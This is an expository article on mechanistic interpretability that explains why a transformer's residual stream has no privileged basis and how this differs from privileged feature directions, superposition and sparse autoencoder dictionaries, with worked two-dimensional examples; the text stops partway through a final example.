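# Linear readers, changes of basis and privileged directions in a transformer's residual stream

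## How transformer layers read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. The network holds a vector, which is a list of d numbers, for each position, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its width d is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones.

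Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations, look for directions in the residual stream that represent things such as French text or an open bracket. This is harder because a transformer mostly multiplies vectors by matrices, and matrices can do the same job in many coordinate systems. Whether the network favours particular directions seems to depend on the few operations that are not matrix multiplications.

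### Vectors, bases and invertible matrices

With d = 2, a vector is an arrow in the plane. The arrow (3, 1) goes three steps along the first coordinate axis and one step along the second. It can be described equally well using any two arrows that do not lie on a single line. Two such arrows form a basis, which means that every arrow in the plane is a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way. For example, the diagonal arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a basis. Since (3, 1) = 2(1, 1) + (1, −1), the arrow has coordinates (2, 1) in that basis. In a space of width d, a basis has d arrows.

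A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each coordinate of the result is the sum of the original vector's coordinates, each multiplied by the corresponding number in one row of the matrix. The matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) turns (3, 1) into (2, 1), so it converts the original coordinates into diagonal ones. This matrix is invertible because the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) converts them back. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) is not invertible because it turns both (3, 1) and (3, 5) into (3, 0), so the original vector can't be recovered from the result.

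Multiplication by a matrix $M$ is linear, which means that $M(x+y) = Mx + My$ and $M(cx) = c\,Mx$ for any number $c$. Many networks also add a constant vector, called a bias, after the multiplication. This changes little, because a matrix alone can have the same effect if one coordinate of its input always equals one.

An invertible matrix can change the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Lengths and angles are determined by the inner product, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates and is zero when the vectors are at right angles. Rotations and reflections preserve all inner products. But the invertible matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the right angle between them shrinks to 45 degrees.

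### One transformer block, step by step

The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the stream at each position starts with the vector for that position's token. The model then applies a stack of blocks (96 in GPT-3), each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that early transformers normalized the output of each of these layers, while modern ones consistently normalize the input. The modern arrangement is called pre-norm.

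The common normalization LayerNorm computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the d coordinates of the stream vector $x$ and returns

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean is linear, since it only removes the part of $x$ that points along (1, 1, …, 1). Multiplying by $\gamma$ is linear as well, and $\beta$ is a bias. The division by $\sigma$ is nonlinear, because $\sigma$ itself depends on $x$. If $x$ doubles, a linear map doubles its output, but LayerNorm returns the same output as before. Elhage and colleagues merge everything except this division into the next matrix. Llama 2 and other models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

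The attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has a query, a key and a value matrix that turn the normalized stream at position $t$ into three short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers:

$$q_t = W_Q \hat{x}_t, \qquad k_t = W_K \hat{x}_t, \qquad v_t = W_V \hat{x}_t.$$

All three steps are linear. The head then takes the inner product of the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $t$, and divides it by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these short vectors. This gives a score $s_{tj}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

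$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(s_{ti})}.$$

The attention score is nonlinear in the stream because it multiplies one linear reading by another, and the softmax that turns scores into attention weights is also nonlinear. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors and multiplies the average by its output matrix, which gives $W_O \sum_j a_{tj} v_j$. This step is linear when the attention weights are fixed. The network adds the outputs of all heads to the stream, which is also a linear operation.

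After a second normalization comes the MLP, which treats each position separately and adds

$$W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} \hat{x} + b_1) + b_2$$

to the stream. The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ is linear and leads to a hidden layer that is typically four times as wide as the stream. The activation function $g$ is nonlinear and elementwise, meaning that it acts on each hidden coordinate separately: ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and GELU is a smooth relative of it. The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ is linear again. Researchers call the hidden coordinates neurons. Each neuron has one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which sets what it responds to, and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which is the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to its response.

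Newer designs change the inside of these layers. SwiGLU, the gated MLP in Llama 3, takes two linear readings of the stream, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of many smaller MLPs and activates a few of them for each token. In both designs, the first operation after normalization is still multiplication by a matrix.

After the last layer, most models normalize the stream once more. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

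Each weight matrix that interacts with the residual stream is either a reader, which takes its input from the stream, or a writer, whose output the network adds to the stream.

| Step | Role | Linear or nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding $W_E$ | writer | linear |
| Normalization | between the stream and a reader | nonlinear in the division only |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | readers | linear |
| Scores and softmax | inside an attention head | nonlinear |
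| $W_O$ | writer | linear |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | reader | linear |
| Activation function | inside the MLP | nonlinear |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | writer | linear |
| Addition | the stream itself | linear |
| Unembedding $W_U$ | reader | linear |
| Final softmax | after the last reader | nonlinear |

The stream's value at any depth is the token's embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. No nonlinear operation acts on the stream itself between layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is unusual, because even ResNets, the image networks with the most similar design, apply activation functions on the stream or whenever a layer takes input from it. They describe the transformer's stream as a communication channel in which information stays until some layer removes it. They also saw hints of such removal in neurons whose output vector points nearly opposite to their input row.

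The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the 25 MLPs before that point together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the 25 MLPs after it.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. When the property is present, the residual stream contains a multiple of a vector called the feature direction. If the directions are $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and the strengths of the features on some input are $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$, the stream is approximately $\alpha_1 f_1 + \alpha_2 f_2 + \cdots$. The strengths may depend on the input in a complicated way; only the step from strengths to stream is linear. A feature direction is different from the row of a reader that detects the feature. Elhage, Hume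 and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, motivate the idea of feature directions with word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". It is doubtful that all concepts have such directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, find good evidence that some do, since adding a single direction to the stream often changes a model's behaviour as expected. They also list counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They warn that a direction that controls a model's refusals, for example, need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

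Superposition is the storage of more features than the vector has dimensions. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that maps five features into two dimensions and recovers them through a ReLU. When all features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Rarity matters because the ReLU can remove the interference from one active feature but not always from two. In a regular pentagon of unit arrows, one active feature of strength 1 gives an inner product of 1 with its own direction, 0.31 with each neighbour and −0.81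 with the other two, and a ReLU with a small negative bias removes everything but the first. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, the inner product is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them, so the recovery fails. *Scaling Monosemanticity* connects superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements.

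A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to find feature directions when nobody has told them what to look for. It learns a dictionary, a list of directions that is usually longer than d (overcomplete), and it tries to write each stream vector as a sum of multiples of only a few entries. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder computes the strengths $c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, a decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x} = M^{T}c$ (here $\hat{x}$ stands for the rebuilt vector), and training minimizes

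$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second, the sum of the strengths times a constant $\alpha$, pushes most strengths to zero. The rows of $M$ are the dictionary entries, and their length is fixed at one because training could otherwise shrink the second term by making them longer. Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to the residual streams of two small Pythia models, with widths of 512 and 1,024. One dictionary entry responded only to apostrophes, and removing it from the stream mainly lowered the score of a following "s". The coordinate axis that best tracked apostrophes, by contrast, carried different information at different strengths. On an automated measure of interpretability, the dictionary entries beat the coordinate axes, random directions and two older statistical methods, though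 the advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. Later dictionaries are much larger relative to the stream. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) includes some with 64 entries per stream dimension, of which 32 entries in total are active at a time.

How much superposition real language models contain is less certain than these methods suggest. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model's width, and concludes that the features' directions must be nearly at right angles. The count rules out exact right angles between all the directions, but it doesn't show that the overlaps are small. It also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which researchers choose before training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025)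 supports superposition with a quantitative match between large language models and a toy model in which many features overlap. Toy models do not always store every feature, though. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow networks gave some features near-zero vectors, even when all features were equally important. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because dictionary methods can return interpretable features where there is no superposition.

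The loss used to train such a dictionary favors accurate reconstruction and few active entries, but it doesn't measure what later layers do with the stream. Those layers read the stream through matrices, and a rotated stream would work equally well if the matrices changed to match. In the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream therefore has no privileged basis, meaning no set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from arbitrary axes. The MLP's hidden layer and the attention weights do have one in that framework, because nonlinear functions act there. However, feature directions are not coordinate axes, and the stream feeds those nonlinear functions at every layer, so the lack of a privileged basis doesn't settle whether the network's later computation depends on one set of directions in the stream or would work as well with another.

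## The invariance argument, premise by premise

The argument that the residual stream has no privileged basis has four premises. It is easiest to state for an idealized transformer without normalization.

1. Every reader is linear. A layer takes in the stream $x$ only through products $Rx$, where $R$ is a matrix.
2. Every writer is linear. A layer adds $Wh$ to the stream, where $W$ is a matrix and $h$ is whatever the layer has computed.
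3. The weights may be any matrices. If one set of weights is a possible network, so is every other set with the same shapes.
4. Two networks with equal outputs on all inputs perform the same computation.

The conclusion is that the stream's coordinate axes have no special role in the computation, because any other basis would do as well. Since the readers and writers are linear, one can rewrite the network in another basis without changing its outputs. The rewritten network is a real alternative to the original because the weights are free to take other values. The choice between the two networks is then arbitrary, by the premise about equal outputs.

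### Re-basing the stream

Let $x_\ell$ be the stream before layer $\ell$, with attention layers and MLPs counted separately. The layer computes

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + W_\ell\, N_\ell(R_\ell x_\ell).$$

The matrix $R_\ell$ stacks all the layer's readers on top of each other, and $N_\ell$ is everything the layer does between reading and writing. In an MLP, $N_\ell$ is the activation function. In an attention layer, it covers the attention scores, the softmax and the averaging, so it also uses readings from earlier positions. The stream starts as $x_0$, the token's column of the embedding matrix $W_E$, and the output scores after the last layer are $W_U x_L$.

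Now choose any invertible d-by-d matrix $A$ and make three replacements everywhere:

$$x \to Ax, \qquad R \to RA^{-1}, \qquad W \to AW.$$

The embedding writes to the stream, so it becomes $AW_E$, and the unembedding reads from it, so it becomes $W_U A^{-1}$. A bias that a layer adds after reading the stream stays the same, but a bias $b$ that it adds to the stream becomes $Ab$.

The new stream starts at $Ax_0$. Suppose that it equals $Ax_\ell$ at every position before some layer. The layer's new readings are then $R_\ell A^{-1} A x_\ell = R_\ell x_\ell$, the same numbers as before. So $N_\ell$ returns the same result $h$, and the stream after the layer is

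$$Ax_\ell + AW_\ell h = A(x_\ell + W_\ell h) = Ax_{\ell+1}.$$

The same step applies at every layer, and at the end $W_U A^{-1} A x_L = W_U x_L$, so every output probability is the same as in the original network. This holds however nonlinear $N_\ell$ is, because its only input is the readings.

A two-dimensional example shows the cancellation. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

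The stream vector $x = (2, 1)$ becomes $Ax = (5, 3)$. A reader with the single row $(3, -1)$ becomes $(3, -1)A^{-1} = (4, -5)$. The original reading is $3 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5$, and the new one is $4 \cdot 5 - 5 \cdot 3 = 5$. Suppose the layer then adds $(1, -1)$ to the original stream, which gives $(3, 0)$. The re-based writer adds $A(1, -1) = (1, 0)$, which gives $(6, 3) = A(3, 0)$. The reading in a later layer with the same reader is 9 in both networks.

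A single $A$ has to serve the whole network because the skip connection carries the stream past each layer unchanged. If we used $A$ before a layer and a different matrix $B$ after it, the stream after the layer would have to be $Bx_\ell + BW_\ell h$. A new writer can supply $BW_\ell h$, but the skip connection still delivers $Ax_\ell$ and has no weight matrix that could turn it into $Bx_\ell$. In the example, let $B$ be the identity, so that the later layer keeps its original reader $(3, -1)$. The stream after the layer is then $(5, 3) + (1, -1) = (6, 2)$, and the later reading is 16 instead of 9. If the stream's values span all $d$ dimensions, $Ax_\ell$ and $Bx_\ell$ agree for all of them only when $A = B$. A network whose layers replaced the stream instead of adding to it could use a different matrix at every depth.

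The same $A$ must also apply at every token position, because all positions share one set of weights. It mixes the d coordinates within a position but does not mix positions. This still leaves a lot of freedom in choosing $A$. For a stream of width 512, it has 262,144 entries, and small enough changes to any of them leave it invertible. The invertible d × d matrices form the group GL(d), which contains the much smaller group O(d) of rotations and reflections.

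Re-basing preserves the products of readers with writers, because $RA^{-1}AW = RW$. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call these products virtual weights, since they describe how strongly one layer's output feeds a later layer's input, as if the two were directly connected. Re-basing also preserves the product of any reading functional $r$ with any feature direction $f$, because the direction moves to $Af$ and the functional to $rA^{-1}$. Moving the row $(3, -1)$ by the rule for directions would instead give $(5, 2)$, and a reading of 31 on $(5, 3)$. For a rotation, the two rules produce the same numbers.

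A change of basis can change lengths and angles. Here $A$ changes the length of $(2, 1)$ from 2.24 to 5.83. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, but $A$ sends them to $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$, which are about 34 degrees apart. For the neurons that Elhage and colleagues took as hints of memory removal, the product of the input row and output vector is negative in every basis, but how close they are to exactly opposite depends on the basis. For any single neuron, a suitable choice of $A$ can bring the angle between them close to 90 degrees.

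### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who call the residual stream's basis arbitrary may mean any of three things, only one of which is the symmetry that the derivation establishes.

*Re-basing* changes the basis of the stream and adjusts every reader and writer to compensate. The resulting model has different weights and different numbers in the stream, but computes the same function.

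*Redescription* writes the same activation as a different sum of vectors, without changing the network. The vector $(2, 1)$ is $1.5\,(1, 1) + 0.5\,(1, -1)$, and it is also $(1, 0) + (1, 1)$. The reader $(3, -1)$ gives 2 on $(1, 1)$, 4 on $(1, -1)$ and 3 on $(1, 0)$, so both sums give a reading of 5. Redescription is possible in every network, including one that applies a ReLU directly to its stream, so it isn't evidence about the symmetry of transformers.

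*Intervention* changes the activation but not the weights. If the stream becomes $(5, 3)$ while the reader is still $(3, -1)$, the reading is 12. Researchers do this when they steer a model by adding a feature direction to the stream. The outputs stay the same only if the change makes no difference to any later reader.

| Operation | Stream vector | Reader | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 5 |
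| Re-basing | (5, 3) | (4, −5) | 5 |
| Redescription | (2, 1), written as 1.5(1, 1) + 0.5(1, −1) | (3, −1) | 5 |
| Intervention | (5, 3) | (3, −1) | 12 |

With its weights fixed, a trained network responds differently to different directions in its stream. In the example, a unit step along one axis changes the reader's output by 3, and a unit step along the other changes it by −1. Re-basing transforms the directions and the readers together, so the network is as sensitive to $Af$ afterward as it was to $f$ before. Confusing re-basing with intervention leads to the mistaken idea that the network is indifferent to directions.

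Confusing re-basing with redescription can also lead to a subtler mistake about sparse autoencoders, which is to treat two different dictionaries for the same stream as equivalent because the basis is arbitrary. Re-basing applies one matrix $A$ to all entries, so if one entry is the sum of two others, it remains their sum. A dictionary with 64 entries per stream dimension contains $64d^2$ numbers, whereas $A$ has only $d^2$, so most pairs of such dictionaries are not related by any re-basing, even if one ignores the order and lengths of the entries. This doesn't show whether one of them describes the network better.

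In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, a paper on distillation (training one model to imitate another), Han (2026) explicitly distinguishes re-basing from intervention and checks the distinction on a small network. The network has a hidden layer of 16 numbers, a ReLU and no normalization, and it classifies points from two interleaved crescents. After training it, Han rotated the hidden vector after the ReLU and applied the inverse rotation to the matrix that reads it. The largest change in any output was about $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. When Han rotated the hidden vector but left that matrix unchanged, the outputs changed by up to 25.5.

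The check confirms the algebra on the reader's side. The network has no skip connection, and because the rotation comes after the ReLU, no writer has to compensate for it. Han tested only rotations but notes that any invertible matrix would preserve the function if the reader absorbed its inverse. That is true in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, a matrix that stretches one direction a million times more than another would magnify rounding errors that a rotation leaves small. Han also rotated activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with a stream of width 896, and compared them before and after the rotation, but did not run a compensated version of the model.

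Other results in the paper illustrate why the shape of the activations doesn't determine the function. Han compared shapes using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that depends on the inner products between activations for different inputs. Rotating the activations doesn't change the score, but applying a general invertible matrix can. In the crescent task, a student trained to match the teacher's shape reached a CKA of 0.79 but agreed with the teacher's classifications only half the time, no better than guessing. A student trained on the teacher's outputs almost always agreed. In a damaged language model, restoring the activations to a CKA of about 0.99 still left perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 100 to 10,000 times higher than the teacher's.

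Han attributes the gap to the later weights, which read the activations in particular coordinates. CKA can't detect whether the activations are in those coordinates, and neither can any other measure that ignores rotations. But a CKA of 0.99 also allows differences that no rotation could undo, so the damaged model's failure doesn't show how much of the loss came from mismatched coordinates alone. The crescent network gives a cleaner case because the two sets of activations differed only by a known rotation, which Han recovered from them to an accuracy of about $10^{-12}$.

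A published model therefore comes in one particular basis. Its weight files contain the readers that fit its own stream, not the equivalent networks in other bases. So comparing coordinate 17 in one model with coordinate 17 in another is meaningless unless there is reason to think their bases match. Within a single model, however, the numbers in a given direction have a fixed relation to the later weights.

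### Why only linear changes of coordinates

Nothing in the idea of a coordinate system requires it to be linear. A point in the plane has polar coordinates, an angle and a distance, and these describe it as completely as two steps along axes do. One could equally well use any reversible function $g_\ell$ to relabel the state before layer $\ell$. If $F_\ell$ is the original function from one state to the next, the relabelled network uses

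$$F'_\ell = g_{\ell+1} \circ F_\ell \circ g_\ell^{-1},$$

where $\circ$ means that the function on the right acts first. Each layer undoes the relabelling of its input, computes what it computed before, and relabels the result. With the input and output left in their original form, the network's function is the same for any choice of the $g_\ell$.

This freedom exists in every network, and it leaves very little structure to interpret. Suppose a function sends three of five possible states to one result and the other two to another. Relabelling the states and results cannot change the sizes of these groups. For smooth functions between vectors, one thing that changes of coordinates preserve is the number of independent quantities a layer passes on. If a layer's output depends on only 22 combinations of its 512 input coordinates, then locally it passes on at most 22 independent quantities in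 every smooth coordinate system. Near a single input, this number is all that is preserved, because suitable coordinates before and after the layer can make its local matrix equal to any other matrix of the same rank. One could therefore always choose coordinates in which a layer looks sparse, so we would learn nothing from finding sparsity.

The invariance argument covers a narrower set of changes because the rewritten network must compute the same function and also be a transformer of the same design. Such a transformer multiplies the stream by matrices, applies the same activation functions and adds its results to the stream. Nonlinear relabellings don't meet the second requirement. For example, the reversible map that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(y_1, y_2) = (x_1,\; x_2 + x_1^2)$ turns $(2, 1)$ into $(2, 5)$. To get the old reading $3x_1 - x_2$, which is 5 here, from the new coordinates, a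 reader has to compute $3y_1 - y_2 + y_1^2$, and no matrix can compute the squared term.

The map doesn't preserve addition either. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the original vector $(2, 1)$ gives $(3, 1)$, which the map turns into $(3, 10)$, so the new coordinates change by $(1, 5)$. If the original vector is $(0, 0)$, the same addition changes the new coordinates by $(1, 1)$. The correct update for a writer in the new network would therefore depend on the stream's current value.

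The requirement that updates remain additions is nearly enough by itself to settle which maps qualify. Suppose that $g$ is continuous and that adding $u$ to the old stream always corresponds to adding some vector that depends only on $u$ to the new one. Then $g(x+u) - g(x)$ is the same for every $x$, and setting $x = 0$ shows that it equals $g(u) - g(0)$. The function $g(x) - g(0)$ therefore turns sums into sums. A continuous function with this property is multiplication by a matrix, so

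$$g(x) = Ax + c$$

for some matrix $A$ and constant vector $c$. Because $g$ is reversible, $A$ is invertible. The network can absorb the constant by adding $c$ to every embedding vector and subtracting $RA^{-1}c$ from the bias after each reader. Han accordingly describes the full symmetry as GL(d) together with shifts of the biases. Where a reader has no bias, the shift is generally unavailable and only $A$ remains.

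How much freedom there is thus depends on which parts of the network have to stay the same. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a network of six hidden neurons and ReLU activations. It multiplies each neuron's value by its own factor, for example −0.2 or 0.3, and adjusts the weights and activation functions so that the network's outputs stay the same. For a positive factor, the adjusted activation function is still a ReLU. For a negative one, it becomes a function that keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero, so the negative factor counts as a symmetry only if the activation function is allowed to change. The argument about the residual stream doesn't require changing the activation functions, because each one receives exactly the same numbers as before.

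### Units and patterns in earlier networks

Long before transformers, researchers debated whether to describe a network by the activity of each unit or by patterns that extend over many units. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) collected work on connectionism, an approach to the mind based on networks of simple units that pass signals to one another. In the chapter *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues prefer to describe human thought in terms of units and their activations, which they then relate to established psychological concepts such as the schema. Smolensky's chapter in the second volume, chapter 22, is titled *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*.

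Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, later named the two levels conceptual and subconceptual. He called the activities of single units subsymbols. A concept that a traditional theory would represent with one symbol typically corresponds to many subsymbols. A connectionist model can be described at either level, but he thought the precise account was at the lower, subconceptual level.

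In a purely linear network, the mathematics gives neither units nor patterns priority. Suppose that the unit activities $u$ change according to $u_{t+1} = Mu_t$, and that $p = Pu$ gives the strengths of as many independent patterns as there are units. Then

$$p_{t+1} = PMP^{-1}\,p_t,$$

which is again a linear network. If $M$ swaps the activities of two units, for instance, the pattern $(1, 1)$ keeps its strength and the pattern $(1, -1)$ reverses its sign. Both descriptions are complete, and the one in terms of patterns is arguably simpler.

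An elementwise activation function breaks this equality, because each unit's new activity depends only on its old activity, while a pattern's new strength can depend on more than its old strength. For example, a ReLU turns the unit activities $(2, -1)$ into $(2, 0)$, which raises the strength of the pattern $(1, 1)$ from 0.5 to 1. The same pattern also has strength 0.5 in $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the ReLU leaves those activities unchanged, so its strength stays at 0.5.

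Choosing between units and patterns changes only how we describe the network, not its weights. Elhage and colleagues added in their 2021 framework that one could also change a transformer's weights without changing its behaviour, by rotating the residual stream and all the matrices that interact with it. They mention rotations, but the derivation above holds for every invertible matrix as long as there is no normalization.

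### What would deny each premise

The division in normalization is the most direct exception to linear reading. An architecture that applied an activation function before multiplying by a matrix would have another.

The premise that layers write linearly is false if a layer normalizes its result before adding it to the stream. The derivation fails for a similar reason in early transformers, which normalized the stream after each layer's addition. That normalization changes the stream nonlinearly between one layer's write and the next layer's read.

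The premise that the weights may be any matrices can fail by design. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same numbers for embedding and unembedding, so that $W_U = W_E^{T}$, where $T$ swaps rows and columns. Changing the basis by $A$ turns the embedding into $AW_E$ and the unembedding into $W_E^{T}A^{-1}$. If the token vectors span the stream, the new unembedding is the transpose of the new embedding only when $A^{-1} = A^{T}$, that is, when $A$ is in O(d). Even without such a constraint, training could make the premise fail by favouring some of the equivalent sets of weights over others.

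The premise about equal outputs is stronger than the argument needs. Two programs can both add up the numbers from 1 to 100, one by going through them and the other with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, and many people would say that they perform different computations. Re-based networks, however, agree on every attention weight and the activation of every MLP neuron, as well as on the outputs, so someone who thinks that intermediate steps matter can still accept the argument. To resist it, one would have to hold that two networks can differ in a relevant way even though all these numbers agree, for example because the computation is simpler to describe in one basis than in another.

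## Coordinate axes and feature directions are different things to privilege

The invariance argument is about coordinate axes, whereas interpretability researchers look for feature directions. A layer can have one kind of privilege without the other, so a residual stream without privileged axes can still have privileged directions.

### Two kinds of privilege

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes with a special role in the network. Word embeddings don't have one, as Elhage and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on superposition, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of an embedding to mean anything.

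A set of feature directions is privileged if something other than the choice of coordinates singles it out. If the rule for finding these directions returns $f_1, f_2, \dots$ for the original network, it must return $Af_1, Af_2, \dots$ for the network re-based by $A$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) call such a rule equivariant in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that a claim about a model's representations has to rest on equivariant rules, since otherwise the claim is about one of many equivalent sets of weights.

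The rule "subtract the vector for *man* from the vector for *woman*" qualifies, because $A\,v_{\text{woman}} - A\,v_{\text{man}} = A(v_{\text{woman}} - v_{\text{man}})$. So does a common method for finding feature directions, which takes the average stream vector over inputs with a property and subtracts the average over inputs without it. Neither rule uses a coordinate axis. The rule "take the first coordinate axis" fails the test because it returns (1, 0) for every network, but re-basing by the matrix $A$ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) moves (1, 0) to (2, 1).

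Coordinate axes can also be privileged without any privileged feature directions. An activation function applied separately to each coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer distinguishes those coordinates even in an untrained network with random weights. After training, the features may still not line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis only as a minimal condition for asking whether a single neuron is interpretable, and note that many neurons respond to several unrelated features.

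A rule can be equivariant without being useful. Subtracting the vector for *cheese* from the vector for *Tuesday* is equivariant too, and the result is probably useless. The symmetry therefore allows privileged directions that move with the weights, but something else, such as the data or the computation in later layers, has to supply them.

### What re-basing preserves

Re-basing preserves every reading $rf$ of a feature direction $f$ by a functional $r$, but generally not the angle between two feature directions. Take the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity (their inner product divided by both lengths) is zero. With the same $A$ as before, they become (2, 1) and (1, 1), with a cosine similarity of

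$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.949.$$

Two features that looked unrelated now look almost the same, although the network's computation hasn't changed. The reader (3, −1), which gave 3 on the first direction and −1 on the second, becomes (4, −5) and gives the same values. Whether one feature disturbs the reading of another depends on the readers as well as the directions, so it can't be determined from the angle between the directions alone.

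Singular vectors fail for a similar reason. The first (right) singular vector of a reader is the input direction that the matrix stretches most per unit of length. For a reader with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), it is (1, 0). The re-based reader has rows (2, −2) and (−1, 2), and its first singular vector points along (1, −1.28). In the original coordinates this is (2.28, −3.56), which lies closer to the axis that the original reader stretched least. The change of basis altered which inputs have length one, and therefore which direction is stretched most.

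Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of basis they survive. In the table below, a number survives if it stays the same, and a vector or subspace survives if it transforms with the residual stream.

| Quantity | Any invertible matrix | Rotation or reflection with uniform scaling | Rotation or reflection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of a functional and a direction | survives | survives | survives |
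| Whether some directions add up to another | survives | survives | survives |
| Dimension of a subspace, or of the overlap of two | survives | survives | survives |
| Cosine similarity, nearest neighbours, CKA | changes | survives | survives |
| Principal components, singular vectors of a reader | changes | survives | survives |
| Length, distance, squared reconstruction error | changes | changes | survives |

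If the familiar analogy *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen* holds exactly in one basis, it holds in every basis. In practice the two sides are only close, so the usual test is to find the word vector with the highest cosine similarity to *king* − *man* + *woman*, and that word can change with the basis.

If we already have a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for the original stream, we can multiply its entries by $A$ and adjust the encoder so that every feature strength stays the same. But training a new autoencoder on the re-based stream may give a different dictionary, because the reconstruction loss measures errors by their squared length. The errors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squared length 2 in the original stream. In the re-based stream they become (3, 2) and (1, 0), with squared lengths 13 and 1, so the loss now penalizes the first far more than the second.

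One could reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are real. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that anyone who attributes such an angle to something more general has to show that it recurs across training runs. The reply is stronger where the architecture itself uses an inner product, as normalization does when it divides by a vector's length.

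### Several codes for one activation

The directions so far have been few enough to form a basis. A dictionary with more entries than dimensions has a further ambiguity, which remains even if we fix the coordinates and the dictionary. Consider three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

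A code lists the strength of each entry. The code (2, 1, 0) gives the activation $2u_1 + u_2 \approx (1.5, 0.866)$. The code (3, 2, 1) gives the same activation, because it adds one more of each vector and $u_1 + u_2 + u_3 = 0$. So does $(2+t,\, 1+t,\, t)$ for any number $t$. No change of basis $A$ removes this ambiguity, because $Au_1 + Au_2 + Au_3$ is also zero.

Suppose an earlier layer computed the strengths 3, 2 and 1 and wrote the corresponding sum to the stream. A later layer receives (1.5, 0.866), the same vector it would receive if the strengths were 2, 1 and 0. No function of this vector, including a transformer's nonlinear operations, can distinguish the two cases, because a function has only one output for each input.

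Later computation can make one of the codes a simpler description, though. Let a neuron read the stream with the row $r = (0,\, 2/\sqrt3)$, which gives 0 on $u_1$, 1 on $u_2$ and −1 on $u_3$, and apply a ReLU. If the strengths are $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the neuron's activation is

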